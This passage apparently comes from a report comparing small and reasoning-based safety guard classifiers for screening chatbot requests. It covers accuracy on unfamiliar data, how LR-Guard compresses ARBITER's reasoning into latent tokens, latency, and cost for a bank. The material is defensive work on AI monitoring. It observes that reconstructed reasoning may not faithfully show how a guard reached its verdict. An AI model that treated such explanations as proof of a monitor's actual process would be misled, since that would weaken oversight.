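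Although the guard is small, preparing it took a lot of work. The researchers generated a million requests, half of them safe and half unsafe, and tried several ways of removing bad examples. Adding 100,000 generated examples raised F1 on ToxicChat from 0.49 to 0.59, but adding a million raised it only to 0.55. Keeping only the generated examples that resembled real ones raised it to 0.77. A bank could therefore spend less on training by selecting its examples carefully, though it would still have to pay to generate and filter them.

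Small guards may have more trouble with unfamiliar data. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) compared several guards on three datasets. LEG is a small fine-tuned guard, ARBITER writes out its reasoning, and LR-Guard shortens that reasoning. Each guard had a separate version trained on each dataset. The table shows average F1 scores, out of 100, for the larger version of LEG, ARBITER and LR-Guard.

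| Test data | LEG | ARBITER | LR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as in training | 84.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 |
| The other two datasets | 73.0 | 76.4 | 76.3 |

LEG scored about 2 points below LR-Guard on familiar data and about 3 points below it on unfamiliar data. The bank might accept that gap for a guard that screens every message. But it would first need to test LEG on its own customers' questions, because all three guards did much worse on datasets they had not trained on.

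### How LR-Guard shortens the reasoning

Reasoning is slow because a language model writes one token at a time and has to run again for each one. ARBITER writes the most plausible harmless reading of the request, then the most plausible harmful reading, and then an assessment of which fits better, all before its verdict. For the betting-shop customer, the harmless reading might be that they are trying to stop gambling, and the harmful reading might be that they are looking for weaknesses in the block.

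LR-Guard replaces the three texts with 32 special tokens: eight for the harmless reading, eight for the harmful one and 16 for the decision. The software adds these tokens after the request, and the model processes them all in one pass. Islam and colleagues trained the model on the correct labels, and also trained it so that its activations at these tokens resemble those that ARBITER produces while reasoning. They trained a second set of added weights to turn the activations back into readable reasoning when someone asks for it.

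The table shows the average time per request in milliseconds on one GPU. The full output includes the words or phrases that make a request unsafe.

| Output | ARBITER, one at a time | LR-Guard, one at a time | ARBITER, batches of 50 | LR-Guard, batches of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 9,360 | 70 | 558 | 25 |
| Full output | 9,821 | 505 | 664 | 61 |

With full output, LR-Guard was about 19 times as fast on single requests and 11 times as fast in batches. Reconstructing the reasoning raised its time for a single request to 2,800 milliseconds, so the bank might do this only when reviewing a disputed refusal. The reconstruction may not reliably show how the guard reached its verdict, because the researchers trained it to resemble ARBITER's text.

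LR-Guard moves much of the computation from handling requests to preparation, since a developer needs a trained ARBITER before training LR-Guard. If the extra training took 20 hours on one GPU, then with full output the developer would recover that time after about 7,700 requests handled one at a time, or about 119,000 in batches of 50. Batching takes more requests to recover the time because it greatly reduces ARBITER's time per request, so replacing ARBITER saves far less.

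Other researchers have shortened reasoning too. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that a guard with 8 billion weights took 57 milliseconds, compared with 792 for GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning. RealGuard's F1 on requests was also slightly higher (82.8 against 81.0). But these comparisons used standard safety datasets, so they don't show whether shortened reasoning also works for a policy the guard has never seen. Sreedhar and colleagues found that one-sentence reasoning did worse than full reasoning when policies contradicted ordinary safety rules, so a bank with unusual rules would need to test shortened reasoning on its own policy.

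### How much delay a user notices

A guard can check a request while the answering model starts work, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, so this check doesn't always add to the customer's wait. Checking the reply is more likely to add to it, because the system may have to hold back text until the guard has checked it.

Checking requests with a guard before the answering model starts can save money if the guard blocks enough of them. If the guard used 57 milliseconds of GPU time per request and the answering model used five seconds on the same hardware, the guard would cover its running cost by blocking just over 1% of requests. Running both at once would shorten the wait but save less.

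Small delays matter more for agents, which may need checks on every message and tool call. NVIDIA (2026) estimates that a single session could require tens or hundreds of decisions. At the reported speeds, 100 checks in a row would take about 6 seconds with RealGuard and 79 seconds with GuardReasoner. NVIDIA says its new hardware can run models that return a single decision up to 20 times as fast as common systems, but it sells that hardware. The bank would also have to count the hardware's price in its cost per request.
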